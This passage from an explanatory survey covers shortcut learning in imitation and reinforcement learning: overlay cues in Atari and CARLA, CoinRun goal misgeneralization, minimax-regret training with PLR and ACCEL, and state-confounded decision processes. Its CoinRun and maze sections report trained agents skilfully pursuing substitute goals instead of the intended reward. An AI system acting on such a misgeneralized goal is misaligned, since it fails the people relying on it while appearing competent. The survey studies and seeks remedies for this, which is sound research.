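| Frostbite | 1,652 | 991 | 1,888 | 1,602 |
| Enduro | 319 | 291 | 315 | 307 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 22.8 |

The digit lowered behaviour cloning's score in all 15 games, with a median loss of about 26%. The losses ranged from 64% in DemonAttack to 1% in Freeway. Freeway's loss may be so small because a player who keeps moving up the screen already does well, so copying the last action does little harm.

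GABRIL beat behaviour cloning by an average of 13.0% without the digit and 27.1% with it. The larger gain with the digit suggests that gaze helps against this cue, although some of the benefit is unrelated to the digit. GABRIL's scores still fell by a median of about 18% when the digit appeared, and by 61% in DemonAttack. OREO's average gain in the same experiments was 13.0% without the digit and 11.3% with it, so hiding objects at random seems to have improved training in general more than it prevented copying.

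A policy might score lower because it copies the digit or because the digit distracts it in some other way. An experimenter could measure a shortcut rate by changing only the digit in a frozen frame and counting how often the policy switches to the action the new digit stands for.

### Brake discs and steering arrows in CARLA

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested GABRIL in the driving simulator CARLA. They chose ten driving tasks that seemed especially prone to causal confusion and recorded 20 human demonstrations of each, 71 minutes in all. No icons showed the previous action. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training set and by 8.5% on unseen routes, more than any other method they compared. This is evidence that gaze helps driving, but it can't show how much of the problem came from copying the previous action.

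*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used the same 200 demonstrations and added the missing cue. Along the top of each frame, a red disc imitates a brake light and arrows show the steering direction, with thicker arrows for more throttle in the previous time step. The icons affect neither the car nor the expert's actions.

The method uses a vision-language model in place of human gaze. The model takes 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists objects that might appear. An object detector then finds and tracks these objects, and the vision-language model selects those that matter for the expert's action, such as a pedestrian in the road but not one on the pavement. Training penalises network activity away from the selected objects.

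Gong and colleagues tested each policy twice on each of the ten training routes and ten new routes. Without the icons, AutoFocus-IL scored 62.4 on the training routes and 30.2 on the new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for behaviour cloning. With the icons, it scored 44.7 and 26.8, still the best of the methods tested, including several that used human gaze. The icons lowered its score by almost 18 points on the training routes, well beyond the statistical uncertainty, and by about 3 points on the new routes, which could be due to chance.

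On a physical robot arm, Gong and colleagues used irrelevant background objects instead of icons. Behaviour cloning lifted a carrot in one of ten attempts, and AutoFocus-IL in seven. This supports using AutoFocus-IL against visual clutter, but not specifically against copying the expert's last action.

### Adjusting the number of cues

The digit and the icons are either present or absent, whereas Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, varied the number of misleading inputs in CartPole. They added 3, 6, 9 or 12 inputs to CartPole's usual four. These "noise variables" were rescaled copies of three of the original inputs, not previous actions. The scaling factor was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and a random number between −1 and 1 at test time.

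A simplified case shows why extra copies could hurt. Suppose the correct action is to push right whenever a variable x is positive, and a policy gives equal weight to x and to each of m copies, all scaled by the same factor c. It pushes right when

x(1 + mc) > 0

In training, c is 1 or 2, so the bracket is positive and the policy is always right. At test time, it is right only if c > −1/m. With one copy, this holds for every possible value of c. With two copies it holds for 75% of them, with three 67%, and with four about 63%. Adding copies gives them more combined influence on the policy, even though they don't become better predictors in training.

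Bica and colleagues trained on five demonstrations from each environment. Behaviour cloning got markedly worse with many noise variables, while their method was largely unaffected. Their method learns a representation from which a second network can't predict which training environment an observation came from. The scaling factor differs between the environments, so a representation that depends on the copies would let the second network identify the environment. Like invariant risk minimization, the method needs training environments in which the cue behaves differently.

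In a medical test, Bica and colleagues added 20 variables to intensive-care records and set each one to match the clinician's decision about mechanical ventilation 10% of the time in one training set, 20% in the other and 80% in the test set. A policy can still use a variable that is usually wrong by doing the opposite of what it indicates. Behaviour cloning matched the clinicians' decisions in 78.3% of test cases, and the new method matched them in 85.5%.

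A designer could adjust a brake lamp in a similar way by making it unreliable. If the expert repeats its action in a share s of time steps and there are only two actions, a lamp that shows the true last action with probability q has an agreement rate of

p = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

With s = 0.99, a perfect lamp gives p = 0.99, one that is right 90% of the time gives about 0.89, and a random one gives 0.5. De Haan and colleagues' two versions of MountainCar sit roughly at the two ends of this range. Training at points in between would show how reliable the lamp has to be before a policy starts to copy it.

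### What an overlay leaves out

An overlay is always visible, stays in the same place and has no effect on the physics. This makes it easy to study, and probably easier to deal with than the cues in real driving. Pfrommer and colleagues could remove theirs with a white square. A gaze mask can suppress icons at the top of the screen because nothing the driver needs is there. But a mask that selects regions of an image can't separate two kinds of information in the same place, such as where a nearby car is and what its apparent movement reveals about the policy's last action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that GABRIL isn't designed to address copying over time.

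A driver needs to know how fast the car in front is moving. A single frame doesn't show this, so a policy should in principle drive better with several frames. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared policies that received the car's recent path with policies that didn't. The path improved predictions on held-out demonstrations, but the policies that had it drove about half as far by the study's distance measure (145 against 269) and needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3. They also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though these figures varied widely. The experiment had no planted cue, so it is better evidence of a practical problem than the Atari digit, but weaker evidence that copying is the cause.

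Wen and colleagues looked for copying more directly. They trained imitators on two successive observations in six simulated movement tasks, then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the experts' in every task. On a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.69 for the expert. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to collect. Some simulated runners never started moving from rest, and one walker fell because its knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

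The correct current action is often the same as the previous one, so erasing all trace of the previous action would also remove useful information. Wen and colleagues therefore train a second network to guess the previous action from the policy's internal representation and the correct current action. The policy learns to make this guess hard. Because the second network already has the current action, hiding what the two actions have in common doesn't help, so training pushes the policy to hide only what the current action doesn't reveal about the previous one.

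Speed is a harder case than the lamp because it both shows whether the driver has been braking and affects how hard the driver should brake next. It is a task-relevant factor by the definition used for the two-bowl scene, since a change in speed, like a change in a bowl's weight, may require a different action from the expert. This is true even if a policy uses speed mainly to copy the driver's last action.

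## How many counterexamples does a reinforcement learner need?

A reinforcement learner has no expert to copy, but it can still learn to rely on a cue that always occurs together with the reward in training. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents perform on new levels. The character starts at the far left, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a single coin. A program generates the levels, so a designer can create as many as needed.

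In the original game, the coin is always at the far right, so running to the end of the level earns the same reward as collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues kept this arrangement for training, which by default used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. At test time, they put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The coin is the task-relevant factor, the right end of the level is the cue, and the levels with the coin elsewhere are the crossed test. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

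A CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the right can collect many coins without seeking them, because they often lie in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent didn't seek the coin out but still collected it in 59.13% of randomised levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so it may have responded to the coin a little. A success rate above one half is therefore weak evidence that a CoinRun agent goes for the coin, and an experimenter needs the invisible-coin score for comparison.

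### Random coins and wider ranges

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal failures, in which it missed the coin and reached the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal failures, and higher shares reduced them further. The further gains suggest that some misses remained at 2%, although later work sometimes makes the stronger claim that this share prevents the problem. The experiment tested no share between zero and 2%, so it doesn't show how few random coins would have helped.

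Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. Nearly every training level was a counterexample, but a mild one, because the coin was never far from the end. In CoinRun, training therefore worked well with either a few counterexamples that placed the coin far from its usual position or many that placed it nearby.

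Mild counterexamples were less effective in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location until the region was quite large.

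The length of an episode can also determine whether training includes counterexamples. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward, avoids monsters, and can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters had gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

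In another of their games, the agent's skill determined when the counterexamples appeared. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it was too clumsy to use up the trees, so chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably both required it to get better at chopping. Once it had improved, it cleared all the trees in most copies of the game and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. A reinforcement learner's experience can change in this way during training, unlike a dataset of recorded demonstrations.

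### Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning

Goal misgeneralization is Langosco and colleagues' term for this skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as the output of a device d with fixed responses:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

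p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. The definition applies when the reward is low in the test but the agent explanation fits the observed paths better than the device explanation. The researchers checked this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, so the evidence from CoinRun rests on simpler tests of behaviour.

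Goal misgeneralization differs from a badly designed reward. CoinRun's reward is correct in every level, but in the training levels it doesn't distinguish between two goals. A perfect link between backdrop and instruction creates the same ambiguity in the two-bowl scene. Shah and colleagues therefore treat some errors of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization, such as when a skin cancer detector responds to the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious marks. Shortcut learning is still more about which features a model uses, while goal misgeneralization is more about which reward function would explain its behaviour.

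Several substitute goals can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to approach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated these by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Their training method, PPO, trains a policy network to choose actions and a critic network to predict future reward. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two networks had therefore learned to rely on different cues from the same levels.

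When both candidates were visible objects, the agent chose by colour rather than shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. This matches the preference for colour over shape in image classifiers, but the test used only one pair of objects.

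### When is the wrong goal nearly optimal?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how rare counterexamples must be before ordinary training can settle on a substitute goal. It measures a policy by its expected return, the total reward it collects in a level, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the substitute goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal.

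Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training, the counterpart of one minus the agreement rate, and a larger share β of the new levels the agent meets at deployment. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the analysis assumes that training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

The first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy pursues the substitute goal perfectly, is within ε of optimal in training, and falls more than βC short of optimal at deployment. This is because any policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε. In every distinguishing level, some way of pursuing the substitute goal loses more than C, so a policy that pursues it that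 way in each of them has an average loss of more than βC at deployment.

Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every level, 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), and training may stop once the average return is above 0.98 (ε = 0.02). An agent that only runs to the end of the level gets a return of 1 in 99% of training levels and may get as little as 0 in the rest, so it averages at least 0.99. A second agent that always goes for the coin but dies in 2% of levels averages 0.98, which is lower. If every level at deployment is distinguishing, the first agent may average as little as 0, while the second still averages 0.98.

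The theorem shows that training can end this way, but not that it will. Raising α just above ε doesn't guarantee success either. A policy that loses more than C on average in the distinguishing levels loses more than αC in training, so training is certain to exclude it only if αC is at least ε. With ε = 0.02 and C = 0.1, α must be at least 20%. Counterexamples are therefore weak evidence for the learner when pursuing the wrong goal loses little reward, even if a person can easily see the difference. Nobody knows ε for a real training run, so researchers have to find the share a learner needs by experiment.

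### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, in which the agent is a mouse in a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. They trained agents with α between 0.00001 and 0.1, and also with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. "Random sampling" in the table means ordinary training on levels drawn at random from the mixture.

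| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Other levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

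The labels are approximate. In some "distinguishing" levels, for instance, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scores zero. Keys and Chests is the least clear-cut of the three. A key earns nothing by itself but opens one chest, so collecting keys is useful when they are scarce. With ten keys and three chests, a mouse that collects every key wastes time. The two goals therefore lead to different timing and detours rather than to separate destinations.

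Below the shares in the table, agents did badly on distinguishing levels. The researchers checked that this wasn't due to a general lack of skill. The agents did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels their scores for the substitute goal rose as their true scores fell. This check serves the same purpose as a shortcut rate.

These percentages represent many counterexamples. Each training update used 256 copies of the game for 128 steps. If each copy received one new level per update, 200 million steps would cover about 1.56 million levels, and 1% of those would be about 15,600 distinguishing levels. That was not enough in Cheese in the Corner. In CoinRun, 2% greatly improved the agents, even though by default they saw only 100,000 different levels, which could repeat many times. The number and share of counterexamples needed therefore differ between games.

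Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. This is consistent with the theorem if more training brings the agent closer to optimal, which makes ε smaller. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps weren't enough to match the regret-based methods described below. Either the low share or the small number of distinguishing levels could be responsible, because 1,500 million steps at 0.01% contain only about 1,170 such levels, fewer than the roughly 1,560 in 200 million steps at 0.1%.

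The availability of the cue also mattered. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid for the walls, one for its own position and one for the cheese. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, six identical grids showed the dish, making the dish easier to learn from than the cheese. With a single dish grid, agents trained with random sampling were fairly robust even with a small share of counterexamples. With more dish grids, they were much more likely to go for the dish. The 1% in the table is therefore specific to six dish grids, and a designer could change it just by changing how the game displays the dish.

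### Looking for the levels where the agent does worst

A different training objective makes the share of distinguishing levels irrelevant in theory. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret instead assumes an adversary that picks the mix of levels Λ on which the current policy has the highest average regret, and looks for the policy that keeps this worst case as small as possible:

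min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

In the earlier example, the agent that only runs to the end has an average regret of at most 0.01 on the training mix. An adversary would give it only distinguishing levels, where its regret can be as high as 1.

The second theorem states that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of optimal at deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. A policy that sees the whole level can choose the best behaviour for each one, so some policy has zero regret on every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one at deployment. Neither α nor the substitute goal appears in the argument, so the designer doesn't have to know which cue might mislead the agent.

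The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look the same, but one requires going left and the other right, with a return of 1 for the correct choice and 0 otherwise. Every policy has an average regret of one half on an even mix of the two. The adversary can always choose that mix, so reducing regret below one half on other levels doesn't improve the objective. A policy that loses half the available return on those levels by following a cue could still count as optimal.

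An adversary that looked for the lowest return would be much worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, and for most training mixes about 80% of the levels it selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. Agents trained on the selected levels failed even on ordinary ones, probably because they almost never received a reward. An unsolvable level has zero regret, since no policy could do better, so an adversary that measures regret correctly gains nothing by selecting it.

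### PLR and ACCEL

No program can search every possible mix of levels, so existing methods approximate the adversary with a buffer of difficult levels. The version of prioritized level replay (PLR) in these experiments works as follows:

1. Draw new levels from the generator, run the current policy on them and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096.
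3. Train the policy on levels from the buffer, and update their estimates.

ACCEL adds a fourth step. It makes small random changes to the levels it has just used, estimates the regret of the altered levels and keeps those with high regret. In the main experiments, each altered level received 12 changes, which could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The changes could therefore produce more counterexamples only from those ACCEL had already found.

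Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. One estimator uses the highest return that any earlier version of the policy achieved in that level. The other computes the best possible return with an exact solver.

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimator avoided the wrong goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, where random sampling failed, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. Based on its training settings, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels from the generator during a full run of Cheese in the Corner at the lowest share, 0.001%. A learner can therefore avoid the wrong goal with very few independent counterexamples if the training method finds them, copies them with variations and returns to them often.

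The comparison holds the number of training steps equal, but the regret-based methods also have to play levels to estimate regret, and their runs took about twice as long. This extra computing can't explain all of their advantage, because in Cheese on a Dish, random sampling did not catch up at the lowest shares even with more than seven times as many training steps.

### Where the adversary misses the problem

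PLR can only replay levels that the generator has produced. As distinguishing levels became rarer, its buffer contained fewer of them, and below some share its agents pursued the substitute goal again. The same happened to ACCEL with the weaker estimator. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, neither method could work in its main form. The researchers then let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests when it edited levels. Because these edits can break the correlation, this version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even though the generator produced none.

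A different weakness appeared in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used the estimator based on past returns. Suppose a level has three chests that a good policy could open quickly, but the agent has never opened more than one. Its best past return and its current return are both about 1, so the estimated regret is close to 0, while the true regret is nearly 2. The adversary then discards a level that the agent needs. The agent is unlikely to get high returns by chance in the distinguishing levels, because they contain few chests. Using the exact solver removed the problem, which suggests that the regret estimate caused it. The problem affected ACCEL more than PLR, perhaps because ACCEL generated more levels like those that scored highly on the faulty estimates.

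Agents with good average scores could still fail when the cheese was in certain positions. The researchers tested one trained agent from each condition in Cheese in the Corner, moving the cheese through 122 positions while keeping the walls and starting point the same. Agents trained with more advanced methods or higher shares of counterexamples generally succeeded in more positions, but some still failed in places. The theorem covers policies whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum, and these agents' regret was not that low.

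### What the designer has to supply

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes that the simulator can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

The first condition is easy to meet in a game with one planted cue. In the two-bowl scene, the designer only has to make the program sometimes choose the backdrop independently of the instruction. The condition is harder to meet for cues that nobody has thought of. If every simulated kitchen has the same kind of floor, no adversary can discover that the robot depends on it. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with adding variety to training, because someone has to anticipate which features may change after deployment.

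The second assumption matters more as the method gets better at finding rare levels. Designers usually check the reward in common situations, so mistakes are more likely to survive in unusual ones, and the method treats a mistaken reward the same way as a genuine counterexample. Suppose a few odd levels rewarded the mouse for touching a wall. Under random sampling, the mistake might have little effect. But an adversary would select those levels, because a cheese-seeking policy has high regret there, and would train the mouse to touch walls in them.

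If no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, the agent might ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explored this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using PPO agents in CoinRun that could consult a supervisor. Their results suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a coin in the middle of a level may not register as unfamiliar, and an agent that uses its internal state to decide when to ask for help could fail to ask in the levels where it needs it.

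## What happens when two parts of a scene are linked by a hidden cause?

Roads are usually busy by day and quiet at night. Daylight and traffic both follow the daily rhythm of the sun and human activity, but neither causes the other. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a cue that differs from the brake lamp, which the driver's own action switches on. A self-driving car trained only on busy days and quiet nights might learn to expect an empty road whenever it is dark, and could then fail on a night when a special event fills the road.

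The sun and human activity are confounders in the causal sense, because they influence both brightness and traffic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a similar case in image classification, where a bird's characteristics determine both its label and the habitat behind it in the photograph.

A reinforcement learner can try each action, so it avoids the kind of confounding in the game with the prize and the frog. But it can't break the link between brightness and traffic, because steering and braking won't put more cars on the road at night.

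### The state-confounded decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t and takes an action a_t. It receives a reward, and the next state depends only on s_t, a_t and chance. Ding and colleagues add a hidden variable c_t, which the environment draws at each step from a distribution P^c:

c_t ~ P^c

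s^i_{t+1} ~ P^i( · | s_t, a_t, c_t) for each part i of the state

reward = r(s_t, a_t)

Parts of the state, such as the brightness and the number of nearby cars, can be correlated because the same hidden variable, c_t, influences several of them. The reward doesn't depend on c_t directly, so c_t affects it only by changing the state. Averaging over c_t gives an ordinary Markov decision process, so the hidden variable makes no difference to the agent until its distribution changes.

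Robustness here means doing well under the worst plausible distribution of c. The designer chooses a distance σ, considers the set U of all distributions within σ of the training distribution, and looks for the policy π with the best worst-case return V:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} V(π; P)

In the two-bowl scene, c could be a biased coin that determines whether the backdrop agrees with the instruction (c = 0) or contradicts it (c = 1). If the agreement rate is p, then c = 1 with probability 1 − p. If σ is measured by total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, the set contains every agreement rate from p − σ to p + σ, within the limits of 0 and 1. A policy that follows the backdrop has a worst-case score of p − σ, or 0 if σ is larger than p, while a policy that follows the instruction always scores 1.

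Standard robust reinforcement learning instead allows any small change to the probabilities of the next state, separately for each state and action. These changes need not reflect anything that could happen to the scene as a whole. Ding and colleagues argue that a small limit on these changes may not cover a busy night, while a large one also covers many impossible events and makes the policy too cautious.

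### A theorem with a coin flip

Their main theorem is that for any episode length T ≥ 2 and any σ above one half, there is a task in which the policy robust to changes in c beats the standard robust policy by at least T/8 in worst-case return. This holds whatever size of change the standard method allows for.

The proof uses a small example in which the state is two bits, starting at [0,0]. The hidden variable c sets the first bit, the agent's first action sets the second, and the state doesn't change after that. The reward at each step is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. In training, c is always 0.

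| First action | Result if c = 0 (training) | Result if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0,0], pays 1 per step | [1,0], pays nothing |
| 1 | [0,1], pays nothing | [1,1], pays 1 per step |

The standard method assumes an adversary that worsens the result of each action separately. This adversary may send action 0 to a state with no reward, but it will not send action 1 to a state with a reward. Action 0 therefore never looks worse than action 1, and the standard robust policy chooses it. But a change in c makes action 0 lose its reward and action 1 gain one at the same time.

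If c = 1 with probability q and the policy chooses action 0 with probability x, the expected return is

1 + (T − 1) · [x(1 − q) + (1 − x)q]

A policy that always chooses action 0 gets 1 + (T − 1)(1 − σ) in the worst case, where q = σ. A policy that flips a fair coin gets 1 + (T − 1)/2 whatever q is, and no policy can guarantee more when σ exceeds one half. The gap between the two guarantees is (T − 1)(σ − 1/2).

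The published proof wrongly assumes that q can reach 3/4 even when σ is smaller. With σ = 0.6 and T = 100, the example gives a gap of 9.9 instead of the stated 12.5. The bound holds when σ is at least 3/4, and the coin flip still does better when σ is above 1/2 but below 3/4.

The example shows that allowing for larger changes of the standard kind can't replace knowing which changes occur together. It doesn't show an agent learning a shortcut, since the agent always starts in the same state and has no cue to follow or ignore. The robust policy also gets less reward under training conditions, 1 + (T − 1)/2 compared with T for always choosing action 0. A robust policy in the two-bowl scene doesn't lose reward this way, because it can read the instruction.

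### Eight tasks with a reversed link

Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks in CARLA and four tasks in Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms.

| Task | Simulator | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | CARLA | Many cars by day, none in the evening | Many cars in the evening, none by day |
| CarType | CARLA | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | Trucks fast, motorcycles slow |
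| Crossing | CARLA | Pedestrian crosses only on green | Pedestrian crosses on red |
| Behavior | CARLA | Other car always accelerates | Other car always slows down to block |
| Lift | Robosuite | Green cube on the left, red cube on the right | Green on the right, red on the left |
| Wipe | Robosuite | Diagonal dirt with a cube on the right, anti-diagonal dirt with a cube on the left | Cube on the other side |
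| Stack | Robosuite | Cube and plate on the same side | Cube and plate on opposite sides |
| Door | Robosuite | Low handle on a near door, high handle on a far one | High handle on a near door, low handle on a far one |

In Brightness, CarType, Lift and Wipe, the correlation links something relevant to the task with something irrelevant, such as the cube's position with its colour. Ding and colleagues call this a distraction correlation. In the other four tasks, both parts are relevant, which they call a composition correlation. For example, a robot that stacks a cube on a plate needs the positions of both, but in training the cube's side predicts the plate's side, so the robot can use one as a cue for the other.

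The other tests recombine elements seen in training, but the Behavior test adds a new one, since the other car never blocked the road in training. An agent may fail this test because the blocking is new, just as a policy in the two-bowl scene might fail in front of a green wall.

The agents receive the state as a list of numbers instead of an image. The list has 12 numbers in three of the driving tasks, 50 in Lift and 110 in Stack. The experiments therefore don't test whether colour is easier than position for an agent to extract from pixels.

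### Making the missing combinations

The agent never observes c, and in these tasks the training data don't show what happens when c changes. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, therefore invents states in which the correlation is broken. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as follows:

1. Let the agent act, and store each state, action, reward and next state.
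2. Take a batch of stored transitions and select a share β of them at random.
3. In each selected state s_t, pick one number i at random. Replace it with the same number from another state s_k in the batch, choosing the k that maximises

   (difference between s_t and s_k in number i)² / (difference in all the other numbers)²

4. Use a learned model to predict the reward and next state that the original action would produce from the altered state.
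5. Train the policy on the mixture of real and invented transitions.

In Lift, step 3 might take a state with a green cube on the left and give it the colour of a red cube from an otherwise similar state. This creates a red cube on the left, which the agent has never seen. The designer doesn't need to know that colour is the cue, because the algorithm eventually alters every number in the state.

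The model in step 4 has learned from the same correlated data, so it could have learned that red cubes behave like cubes on the right. To discourage this, the model contains a table of ones and zeros, called a causal graph, that determines which inputs can affect each output. Training penalises the number of connections, so the model tends to drop inputs it doesn't need. In plots of invented Lift data, the model without the graph mixed the colours but got the positions wrong, while the model with the graph got both right.

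Swapping numbers can also break real links. If the gripper is holding the cube, for example, changing the position of one but not the other produces an impossible state. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such swaps can reduce performance. The algorithm also makes random swaps instead of searching for the worst distribution of c, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting policies.

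### What the scores show

The table gives average rewards, scaled so that plain SAC's reward in the training environment is 1. The six other baselines include SAC trained with random noise added to the states, an adversary that perturbs the agent's observations, and another method that creates data by recombining parts of recorded transitions.

| Task | SAC, shifted | Best other baseline, shifted | RSC-SAC, training | RSC-SAC, shifted |
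|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

When the correlation changed, plain SAC's average score across the tasks fell from 1 to 0.40, while RSC-SAC still averaged 0.91. RSC-SAC scored near 1 in five of the tasks, so those shifted environments aren't much harder in themselves. It scored lower in Stack and Door, and finding out how much reward is attainable there would require training an agent on all the combinations.

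Training with Gaussian noise, a standard kind of robust training, gave lower shifted scores than plain SAC in six of the eight tasks, although some of the differences were tiny. This kind of training did help against noise. With slight random noise added to Lift at test time, plain SAC scored 0.77, the best noise-trained agent 0.96 and RSC-SAC 0.94. With ten times as much noise, all of them scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

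Ding and colleagues also tried plain SAC with a penalty that encourages the networks to use fewer inputs. The penalty helped with distraction correlations but not composition correlations. This makes sense because an agent can ignore the cube's colour in Lift but needs both positions in Stack.

It is less clear how much of RSC-SAC's advantage comes from breaking the correlation. Removing the part that perturbs the states lowered the score from 1.02 to 0.66 in Behavior and from 1.04 to 0.96 in Crossing, but both scores were still above plain SAC's 0.13 and 0.81. In Behavior, more than half of the improvement over SAC remained. Removing the causal graph had a larger effect, lowering the scores to 0.51 and 0.87.

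The results also don't include a shortcut rate, so plain SAC's 0.58 in Lift doesn't show how often the arm reached for the side the colour suggested.

### Two points on a curve

In seven of the eight tasks, the link is perfect in training and reversed in the test, so the coin c is always 0 in training and always 1 in the test. The experiments show that agents can fail badly after such a change, but not how strong the link must be before agents start to rely on it. An agent trained at an agreement rate of 0.98 might do almost as badly as one trained at 1, or nearly as well as one trained without any correlation.

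Ding and colleagues varied β, but their results don't answer this question because β is the share of transitions that the algorithm alters, not the share of episodes in which the environment breaks the link. In Lift, altering half of each batch changes any given one of the 50 numbers in only about 1% of transitions. The agent performed well in both environments when β was between about 20% and 70%. At 1%, it was no more robust than plain SAC, and above 80% it did badly in both.

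A graded version of Lift would be easy to specify:

1. Place the cube on the left or right with equal probability at the start of each episode.
2. Give it the usual colour for that side with probability p, and the other colour otherwise.
3. Train several agents from different starting weights at each of several values of p, such as 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.98, 0.995 and 1.
4. Test every agent on the same matched scenes, with each cube position shown once in red and once in green.
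5. Plot the reward and the shortcut rate against p.

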